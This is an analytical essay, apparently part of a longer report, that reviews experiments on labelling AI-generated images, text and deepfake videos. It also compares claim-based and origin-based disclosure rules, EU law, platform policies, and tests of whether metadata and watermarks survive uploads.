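A label can make people judge a text less accurate. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reports a survey of a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, laid out like a BBC news page. For half of them, the article ended with an AI icon and a note that ChatGPT had generated it. These readers rated its accuracy 0.16 points lower on a five-point scale than the other readers did, and they were less interested in learning more about the policy. But they supported the policy just as much and were no more worried about misinformation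 online.

In an experiment described by the news site The Debrief, more than 400 people judged social media posts about science. The AI label made false posts seem more credible and true ones less so.

### Still images

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments in late 2023 with 7,579 Americans. Each person saw one social media post with an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. Some posts had a label in a small banner below the image. After an unrelated task, people rated how strongly they believed the post's main claim. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations on average in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second.

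The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "false" by 0.23 and "manipulated" by 0.27, although the gap between "AI-generated" and "false" could be chance. In the second, the researchers combined a process label with a harm label, telling people both that AI had generated the image and that it could mislead. This lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations, no more than the sum of the two labels' separate effects.

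The process label, "AI-generated", had no significant effect on willingness to share in either experiment, while the three other labels in the first experiment all reduced it. But people said that labels mentioning AI told them more about how the image was made. A harm label therefore seems better for slowing a hoax, and a process label for telling people where an image came from.

A German experiment found no difference between the two kinds of label. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 Instagram users 12 posts, half with genuine news photographs and half with AI images, and asked whether the event in each had really happened. "AI-generated" and "Misleading" each lowered belief in the labelled images by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the small print under "Misleading" also said that the post contained AI-generated media, so both labels disclosed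 the images' origin.

Every post in Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments was misleading, so the results can't show whether labels help people tell true from false or just make them doubt anything with a label. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues designed the survey in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* to separate these two effects. They showed 1,354 Americans and Europeans 24 posts that combined AI images or genuine photographs with true or false claims, six of each combination. A control group saw no labels. A second group saw a label on every AI image. A third group saw the same number of labels, but one in three images was marked incorrectly, so some photographs had labels and some AI images had none.

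Labels helped with the posts they are meant for, which are false claims with AI images. People rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% of the time when it didn't. But people in the groups with labels were also more likely to reject true claims beside AI images and to accept false claims beside genuine photographs. Overall, they were slightly worse than the control group at telling true claims from false ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and the absence of one as a sign that it was true.

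### True stories under a label

*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people judged political news posts. Here too, labels on AI images lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

Some of this loss may be justified. The comparison group saw the same AI images without labels, and people who took them for photographs had false evidence for the claim. A label that removes this evidence should lower belief a little. It does harm only if it pushes belief below what it would have been had people read the claim without a picture. Höltervennhoff and colleagues had no group that read the claims without pictures, so their survey can't show how much of the loss was justified.

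The penalty is also a weaker argument against origin-based rules than it appears, because the AI images in that survey were realistic and accompanied news-like posts. The broad version of a claim-based rule would require labels on most of them too. The additional labels under an origin-based rule would go on pictures that nobody presents as records, and few experiments have studied those. The closest is *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), in which 105 participants trusted AI images on low-stakes subjects more than those on high-stakes ones, and more detailed labels did not make them engage less. This suggests that a label on the essayist's picture would do the essayist little harm, though a sample of 105 provides little evidence about small effects.

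Publishers may also lose trust when they don't use a label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) gave 2,870 British adults the same news article with either an agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many people thought the real photograph was synthetic. Those who believed they had seen an AI image rated the outlet about ten percentage points lower, even when they were wrong, and their interest in its newsletter was lower by a similar amount. Labels reduced the drop in ratings slightly. Readers who already distrust the news may be quicker to suspect AI, so the suspicion may not account for the whole gap. Still, a publisher who leaves off a label to avoid looking bad can't assume readers will believe the picture is real.

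The reason a publisher gives for using AI images also affects how viewers respond. *Unspectacular Feed* summarises a study by Li and Lu in which people responded better to AI news images when the stated reason was to protect someone's privacy than when it was to save money, though they still trusted the organisation less than if it had used photographs. Amnesty's reason for using AI pictures of Colombian protesters was privacy, but it disclosed only, in a small note, that AI had produced them.

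### Video

Labels on video leave more of the false impression in place. Clark and Lewandowsky, in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, made their own videos so that no participant could have seen them before. In their second experiment, 275 Americans read about John Carter, a fictional local official. Most then watched a minute of footage, set in a bar, in which he seemed to admit taking a bribe. Some saw a real recording of an actor, and others saw a version with another man's face. Before the video, participants received no warning, a general warning that deepfakes exist, or a specific warning that this video had been flagged as a deepfake. They then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty).

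| Warning before the video | Average guilt rating, deepfake | Average guilt rating, real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

A control group, for whom the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession, averaged −0.29. The specific warning therefore removed well over half of the deepfake's influence but not all of it. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so the exact figures are rough, but the other two experiments had similar results. In the first experiment, 52 people accepted the warning and said the video was fake, but 28 of them still relied on what Carter said in it to conclude he was guilty. The third used a fully AI-generated video of a vegan influencer confessing to eating meat.

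Carter is fictional, and people knew almost nothing about him except what the video contained. Some may have assumed that the story needed him to be guilty, and Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Another possible explanation is that a fake recording can show something that did happen, so a warning about its authenticity doesn't settle whether Carter took the money.

Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, gave 1,250 people in the UK a written account of a fictional hit-and-run accident. Most of them also saw a deepfake video of a witness naming a local politician as the driver. Some viewers read a warning that the video had been flagged as a deepfake and that its content was therefore "likely to be false". The warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt considerably, but people who read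 it still thought him guiltier than people who read only the written account did.

*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which deepfakes lowered support for the politicians they targeted, even among viewers who suspected the videos were fake. Fact-checks did not fully repair the damage.

A label tells viewers that a video is not a record of real events, but these experiments suggest that they still partly believe what it shows. This is a problem for a claim-based rule, which lets a publisher show an invented confession if it is clearly labeled, and equally for an origin-based rule, which requires the same label. The finding supports the newsrooms' practice of keeping synthetic scenes out of news reports altogether. The warnings in these experiments were blunter than the EU's "AI" icon, and people read them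 before watching, so a small icon in the corner would probably reduce belief less.

The right-hand column of the table shows how much a mistaken warning weakened the effect of a real confession. People who saw the real recording after the specific warning gave Carter a rating of 1.29, compared with 2.18 without it. The general warning also lowered the rating, to 1.49, although it didn't make people more likely to say that the recording was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

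### What a missing label seems to promise

When some false headlines carry a warning, people find unmarked headlines more believable. Psychologists call this the implied truth effect, a term that comes from fact-checking research done before AI labels were common. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether AI labels have a similar effect. In the groups with labels, only three of the six AI images were labelled. People who had seen labels rated the unlabelled images 0.019 higher on the 0-to-1 scale, about a fifth of the size of the drop for labelled images.

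This small rise may be partly a benefit, because it was 0.024 for genuine photographs and 0.011 for unlabelled AI images, and the second figure could be chance. The study was too small to settle whether labels mainly make people more willing to believe real photographs. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic.

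Some inference from a missing label is reasonable. Pawelczyk and colleagues showed participants six genuine photographs and six AI images. When three of the AI images were labelled, six of the nine unlabelled images were genuine, so the chance that an unlabelled image was real rose from 50% to 67%. A viewer who knew this and had no other clue should have become 17 points more confident that an unlabelled image was real. Participants' confidence rose by about two points, perhaps because nobody had told them how the labels worked.

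A missing label deserves much less confidence on real platforms. *Unspectacular Feed* cites an audit by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which only 33% of expert-identified deepfakes carried a platform's label. If ten in every hundred realistic news pictures were synthetic and platforms labelled a third of those ten, about 93% of the unlabelled pictures would be genuine, compared with 90% of all the pictures. The missing label would be a weak hint that a picture is genuine, and treating it as a guarantee would be a serious mistake.

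Höltervennhoff and colleagues' result is more worrying because it concerns the claims as well as the pictures. In one of their groups, every AI image had a label and no photograph did. People who inferred that an unlabelled picture came from a camera were right, but they also believed the false claim beside it. The same mistake would make the misdated clip from Negros Oriental more believable, since neither a claim-based nor an origin-based rule would label it. Earlier work on text headlines found no such effect, so it may be limited to pictures.

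Hardly any evidence exists on what viewers infer when a video has no label. *Deepfakes* (2024), a master's dissertation at the London School of Economics, had 163 people sort 16 videos into real and fake, with warnings on four of the eight deepfakes. That is probably too few people to detect an effect as small as the one Pawelczyk and colleagues found.

### If people knew that only records carry labels

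If everyone obeyed an origin-based rule, a missing label would mean that AI had not made the picture. Under a claim-based rule, it would mean that the picture is either genuine or not presented as a record. A viewer who understood this would consider the setting. In a dated news report, a missing label would be as reassuring as under an origin-based rule, but the viewer couldn't use it to tell whether AI had made a picture illustrating an essay about the year 2100.

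In principle, viewers who know that only synthetic records need labels should be less likely to infer that an unlabeled illustration is not synthetic, but just as likely to infer this about an unlabeled record. They might even trust unlabeled news pictures more, because they would no longer see labels on greeting cards and book covers. No published experiment appears to have tested this by telling viewers about the rule.

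The nearest evidence suggests that explaining the rule to viewers would change little. Höltervennhoff and colleagues told their labelled groups that the platform had a system for labelling images that might be AI-generated, which concerns origin, not truth. People still treated the missing label as a sign that the claim was true. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) reports that the implied truth effect also persists when researchers explain the labelling policy. A claim-based rule is harder to explain than either policy, since viewers would have to remember that an unlabelled picture may be synthetic if it is only an illustration.

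The same paper, however, describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Describing a profile as AI-written lowered trust only when participants believed they were looking at a mixture of AI and human profiles. The experiment used text, but it suggests that the meaning of a label depends on what people think the unlabelled items are.

Under a claim-based rule, most viewers would probably assume wrongly that an unlabelled image was not made with AI. In five online discussion groups, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 18 people which AI images should have labels. One participant would leave a dog, a pie or a car unlabelled but wanted labels on politicians and global events, which is roughly the line a claim-based rule draws. The groups found borderline cases hard to decide, and most participants eventually wanted a label on every AI image.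 People who expect that will take the essayist's unlabelled street for a photograph of a real one unless the essay makes the invention obvious. Such mistakes are usually minor, but a claim-based rule would produce more of them than an origin-based rule that people obeyed.

A fairly simple experiment could directly test what viewers infer from a missing label. Researchers would show everyone the same feed of news posts, essays and advertisements, labelling only the synthetic images presented as records of real events. They would tell one group that all AI images are labelled, tell another the actual rule, and tell a third nothing. They would then ask participants whether they think each unlabelled picture is a photograph and whether they believe the claim beside it.

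A label for genuine photographs might work better than an explanation. Pawelczyk and colleagues note that a "verified" tag on true headlines removed the implied truth effect in earlier research, and they suggest testing a "human-made" label on images. Signed camera records could supply such a label for the few photographs that have them.

### Label fatigue

Barata Mir's worry that people will tire of labels is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it properly for AI labels by following people through weeks of labelled feeds. Wittenberg and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that labels become less effective with repetition, but they showed each person a single post. Höltervennhoff and colleagues' participants saw 12 labels in about ten minutes and still responded to them.

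Some people overlook labels. A few participants in Wittenberg and colleagues' study said they hadn't noticed the banner at first, although they had only one post to look at. Adena and colleagues found that readers remembered poorly where a news picture had come from.

Familiarity could also help. Wang and colleagues had half of their sample first read a short explanation of how generative AI produces text and images, and the label lowered the article's perceived accuracy less for those readers. People who get used to AI labels may stop reading them as a sign of falsehood, which would help true stories with AI pictures. They may also stop noticing the labels, which would help hoaxes. An origin-based rule would speed up either change because people would see more labels.

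## What happens when an image is shared outside its first setting

A claim-based rule lets an essayist publish an AI picture of a flooded street without a label, because the essay makes clear that the picture is invented. When a stranger copies the picture and posts it as "our street this morning", the duty to disclose falls on the stranger. Some reposters don't know that AI made the picture, and those who do usually want people to think it is real.

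The most serious practical objection to a claim-based rule is that people can copy any picture it exempts and share it in a different setting. Disputes about what a caption implies affect only a minority of posts, and a presumption can settle many of them. Copying can affect every exempt picture, and more realistic illustrations are more useful to hoaxers.

### From artwork to hurricane photograph

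In 2019 a digital artist combined a picture of Miami with a picture of storm clouds from Kansas. Snopes' *Fake Photo Doesn’t Show Real Hurricane Over Miami, Florida* reports that people began sharing the artwork on social media when Hurricane Ian reached Florida on 28 September 2022. One reader asked the fact-checkers whether it showed the storm arriving at Fort Myers, and others mentioned Miami. The illustration could be mistaken for a record of Ian without being altered, because a real hurricane was now hitting Florida. Snopes warned that the picture would probably return whenever a hurricane heads for the state.

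An AI-generated image can also become more misleading when people share it outside its first setting. In October 2026 people shared an image of a man in midair, apparently thrown from the Goliath roller coaster at Six Flags Over Georgia. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Shows Man In Midair After Being Thrown From Goliath* (2026) traced it to an AI-generated reel from 2025 that showed invented theme park collapses. A single frame of one named ride gives viewers much less reason to suspect a fake than a reel in which one ride after another falls down.

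### Who owes disclosure at each step

Suppose somebody made and reposted the roller coaster reel today, and that viewers of the original could tell the collapses were invented.

| Who | Claim-based rule | EU law |
|---|---|---|
| Company that supplies the AI tool | No duty to label | Mark the file |
| Person who makes and first posts the reel | No duty | No duty if viewers don't expect the scenes to be real, or if the person posts privately |
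| Person who reposts one frame as a real accident | Disclose, if they knew or ought to have known that AI made it | No duty under the AI Act |
| Platform | No duty, unless it makes the claim itself | No duty under the AI Act, but the Digital Services Act expects the largest platforms to act |

The AI Act doesn't count a reposter as a deployer. When a repost is the first to present a synthetic image as a record of something real, the Act therefore doesn't require anyone to correct that claim at that point.

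The European Commission fills some of the gap by pointing to other rules and giving advice. It notes that a broadcaster that shows a deep fake made by a private person may have to label it under other laws or its professional code. It also says that deployers whose content passes through several companies should make sure the label reaches the audience, for instance by requiring it in their contracts with distributors. This would help if the insurer's advertisement ran on partner websites, but not if strangers reposted it, which deployers need not foresee.

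An origin-based rule would make the essayist label the picture from the start, but visible labels get lost in much the same way as captions do. On a platform, the label usually belongs to the post, so a person who saves the picture or takes a screenshot leaves the label behind. Instagram's newer label for AI-generated profiles, which TechRepublic's *Instagram Cracks Down on AI Influencers That Pretend to Be Real* describes, is even easier to lose because it is attached to the account. A notice inside the picture lasts longer, though anyone can crop it out of a corner. The objection therefore supports putting a durable marker in the file much more than it supports making the essayist print a label.

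### Article 35(1)(k) of the Digital Services Act

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act require platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, such as harm to elections or public security. Article 35 lists possible measures, including, in point (k), making certain images, recordings and videos distinguishable "through prominent markings" and giving users an easy way to flag them.

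The provision covers generated or manipulated content that otherwise meets nearly the same test as a deep fake under the AI Act, but it doesn't mention AI. Rijsbosch and colleagues read it as also covering computer graphics, Photoshop work and video game footage. The Miami storm would qualify, although neither a claim-based nor an origin-based rule for synthetic media would apply to it.

The provision also suits reposted pictures because it applies whether or not the person who posted the content was acting professionally, and because it concerns content as the platform presents it to users. The second feature suggests that it covers the repost with its new caption, even if the original was innocent.

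The provision does not cover the misdated clip from Negros Oriental, because nobody generated or manipulated the footage. A platform may choose other measures instead of labels if they are reasonable, proportionate and effective. But the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend labels, which should stay on the content when users share it again on the same platform. Neither the Act nor its guidance specifies what the label should look like or how platforms should find the content.

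Rijsbosch and colleagues tried these criteria on 500 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. They classed 75 as deepfakes, of which 72 were probably made with generative AI, so the wider scope added little in that sample. After a shared practice round, pairs of coders agreed on 79% to 98% of the main judgments. They still found it hard to classify videos that mixed real and generated segments.

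They also assumed that realistic and plausible content on a public feed would almost automatically falsely appear authentic, with rare exceptions such as a news item that is clearly about a fake. A feed gives viewers so little context that testing how content is presented is nearly the same as testing whether it is realistic.

### What the platforms ask of uploaders

The platforms' own rules mostly depend on realism. YouTube's *Disclosing use of GenAI content* requires creators to disclose photorealistic content that they have generated or meaningfully altered with AI. The rule covers content that makes a real person appear to do something they didn't do, alters footage of a real event or place, or shows a realistic scene that never occurred. Its examples include a tornado moving towards a real city and extra footage of a surfer in Maui for a travel promotion, so advertising is not exempt.

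YouTube exempts minor edits that couldn't mislead viewers about "what actually happened", wording close to that of a record claim. It also exempts an AI backdrop that makes a car appear to move, and gameplay footage, though footage from a realistic war game could pass for real combat. An earlier version of the rule, YouTube's *Disclosing use of altered or synthetic content*, covered realistic content made with any editing tool, but the current one applies only to AI.

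Meta requires a label on Facebook, Instagram and Threads for photorealistic video and realistic audio that was digitally created or altered, with or without AI. The requirement doesn't cover still images, though Meta may label those itself if it detects AI signals. One of Meta's examples of a video that needs a label shows people walking around an outdoor market. The scene is trivial and Meta doesn't mention a caption, so the requirement depends on realism alone.

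TikTok's community guidelines (2024) required a label on AI-made or edited media with realistic-looking scenes or people. Users could add a caption or sticker instead of using TikTok's own label. The guidelines banned fake crisis events even with a label. The newer wording, reproduced by the archive ConductAtlas, still requires labels based on realism and forbids AI content that misleads about matters of public importance.

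X's *Authenticity* policy (2025) is the exception. It does not generally require users to disclose AI. Instead, it forbids manipulated media "shared as authentic" that may cause widespread confusion on public issues, endanger public safety or do serious harm. It also forbids genuine media with a false context, such as the wrong place or date, if the same effects are likely. Users may share either kind in ways that do not deceive. The policy combines a claim test with an effect test and applies regardless of the tool used, so it could cover both the Miami storm and the Negros Oriental clip. However, X says that it may not act when it can't reliably tell whether media is misleading.

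On 3 March 2026, days after American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, X began requiring creators in its revenue-sharing programme to disclose when their videos of armed conflict are AI-made. Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* calls this the platform's first AI disclosure requirement and reports that violators lose their payments for 90 days, or permanently if they repeat the offence. According to 404 Media's *X will stop paying people for sharing unlabeled AI generated war footage*, many of the AI videos then on X were presented as showing Iranian missiles hitting Israel. The rule does not apply to users outside the programme.

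| Platform | What the rule depends on | Tools covered | AI flood picture posted as this morning's news | Same picture posted with the essay on 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube (in a video) | Realism and AI use | AI only | Disclose | Disclose |
| Facebook, Instagram, Threads | Realism | Any digital tool | Disclose if it is a video; no duty for a still | Same |
| TikTok | Realism | AI or editing | Disclose; TikTok may remove it anyway | Disclose |
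| X | Presentation as authentic, and likely confusion or harm | Any, including genuine footage out of context | Forbidden if confusion or harm is likely | No duty |

Only X distinguishes between the hoax and the essay. The other rules are easier for uploaders to follow, and they apply when the picture first reaches the platform, possibly before anybody misuses it. But all of them require uploaders to answer questions about content that many uploaders did not make. Somebody who reposts the roller coaster frame in good faith will honestly but wrongly answer "no" when YouTube asks about AI use.

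### What survives an upload

A mark in the file could still identify a shared image as synthetic, if the mark survives and the platform reads it. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) described posting a video from OpenAI's Sora, with C2PA metadata, to eight platforms. All eight stripped the metadata. Only YouTube labeled the video, with the words "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to click to see.

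The online publication Indicator ran larger tests. Its *Tech platforms fail to label AI content*, from the same month, reports that five platforms labelled 169 of 516 AI posts. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* covers a second round in March 2026, which used more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. Results also varied with the tool and the device used for the upload.

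Some of the failures came from platforms reading different signals. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress* notes that Instagram recognised some images from Meta's own generator that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed, although Meta had marked the images with a standard IPTC field.

In the most recent test (Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026), Instagram labelled 14 of 17 uploads, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Instagram's result looks like a large improvement on March, but the tools were different, the numbers are small, and the researchers used one empty account over a short period. In their wider sample of posts, about 40% of Instagram's AI labels appeared only in the post's description, where few people scrolling past would see them.

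They then downloaded their posts to see what was left in the files, which matters most when content is copied between platforms. Most of the original signals were gone, and those that remained were ones that Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools could detect. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file, as TikTok (2024) had promised when it adopted C2PA metadata. YouTube did so for some files.

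Watermarks seem to survive much better than metadata. In one case from October 2026, Full Fact's *Viral image of protesters waving Palestinian flags outside the Eiffel Tower* (2026) found Google's SynthID watermark in a picture that had already spread widely. Metadata would probably have disappeared at the first upload.

A surviving watermark is useful only to someone with the right detector. In August 2026, Indicator found detectors for six of thirteen AI companies and fooled all but one of them. Detectors also make mistakes when nobody is trying to fool them, as Google's did with the altered picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong.

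### What the Digital Services Act database counts

The Digital Services Act requires platforms that remove, demote or otherwise restrict a post to give the user an explanation, called a "statement of reasons", and file it in a public database. Sekwenz filtered this database for content tagged as synthetic media and found about 153.1 million statements between September 2023 and April 2026. Facebook filed 118 million of them and Instagram 31 million.

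Removal accounted for about 129.8 million statements, demotion for 19.1 million, and labels for 1.42 million (under 1%). Platforms began about 98% of the cases themselves, so user tools for flagging suspect content play almost no part in these figures.

Sekwenz warns against concluding that platforms delete synthetic media and hardly ever label it. The database counts statements, so one picture may appear many times. The tag describes the type of content, not the reason a platform acted, so a platform may have removed an AI image because it was pornographic or a scam. The dataset contains few labels, but it doesn't measure how often platforms label content outside it or how much synthetic media exists.

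Rijsbosch and colleagues add that TikTok and YouTube don't appear to use the tag, and that nobody can filter the four platforms' entries for labelling decisions. The database therefore can't show whether a label follows a picture from one post to the next. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's moderation decisions, addressed this problem in February 2024. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, the Board recommended labelling AI-altered media that could mislead and applying the label to every identical copy on Meta's platforms. Matching identical copies is a well-established technique, and it would work even on a file that no longer carried a mark, provided that somebody had identified the first copy.

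### Hidden marks on every file, labels on record claims

The two approaches can be combined by requiring every AI tool to put a hidden mark in each file it produces, and requiring a visible label only from a person who presents the file as a record of real events. The EU already has most of this in place, but its labelling duty applies to whoever used the AI, not to someone who later presents the file as a record.

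The combination answers much of the objection about copying, because the essayist's file may still contain evidence of its origin when a stranger posts it. It also makes the reposter's duty fairer, because "ought to have known" is a vague standard when nobody can tell by looking, but a much clearer one once providers offer free detection tools. A local news page then has little excuse for printing a stranger's flood picture without a ten-second check, though a teenager sharing it with friends has more.

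Platforms can help when a teenager reposts a synthetic image without knowing what it is. If the software detects an AI mark during the upload, it can tell the user and ask whether the post presents the picture as a real scene. YouTube already asks creators about AI use, so only the question about the claim would be new. A user who then leaves the post up without a label can no longer say they didn't know the image was synthetic, and a hoaxer would have to give a false answer that the platform has on record.

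Without such a question, a claim-based rule backed by marks would operate much like an origin-based one within feeds. A platform's software can read a mark but not the purpose of a post, so the easiest course is to label every marked file. YouTube does nearly this, and doesn't let creators remove a label based on C2PA metadata. The essayist who shares the picture in a feed would therefore still get a label.

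Requiring a label when an essay's image is shared in a feed seems tolerable for realistic pictures, because the essay isn't beside the picture and viewers may well take it for a photograph. The requirement would be a poor one for cartoons, minor retouching and scenery, where a label would correct no false impression. No label would be necessary on the essayist's own page, where the setting still shows how the picture is meant to be taken.

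Even if the arrangement works as intended, people who want to deceive can use a generator that adds no mark, or try to remove one. The Commission's guidelines apply the marking duty to open-source systems too, but a person who runs such a system at home can often switch the marking off. Some commercial tools also fall short. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' test, files from the video generator Luma had a visible watermark but no machine-readable signal. And if people come to expect marks on AI files, they may mistake an unmarked file for a photograph, as they do when a label is missing.

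Labels can also come too late. The deepfakes in Rijsbosch and colleagues' sample had a median of 160,000 views, and a label added to a picture of a flood the day after it is posted misses most of its audience. Pictures forwarded in private messages are harder still to label, because they may never be checked by software that looks for a mark or seen by a stranger who recognises them.

Marks also don't help with pictures made without AI. Article 35(1)(k) gives the largest platforms a reason to label the Miami storm, but a correction to the old clip from Negros Oriental has to come from a fact-checker, another user or a platform with a policy like X's.
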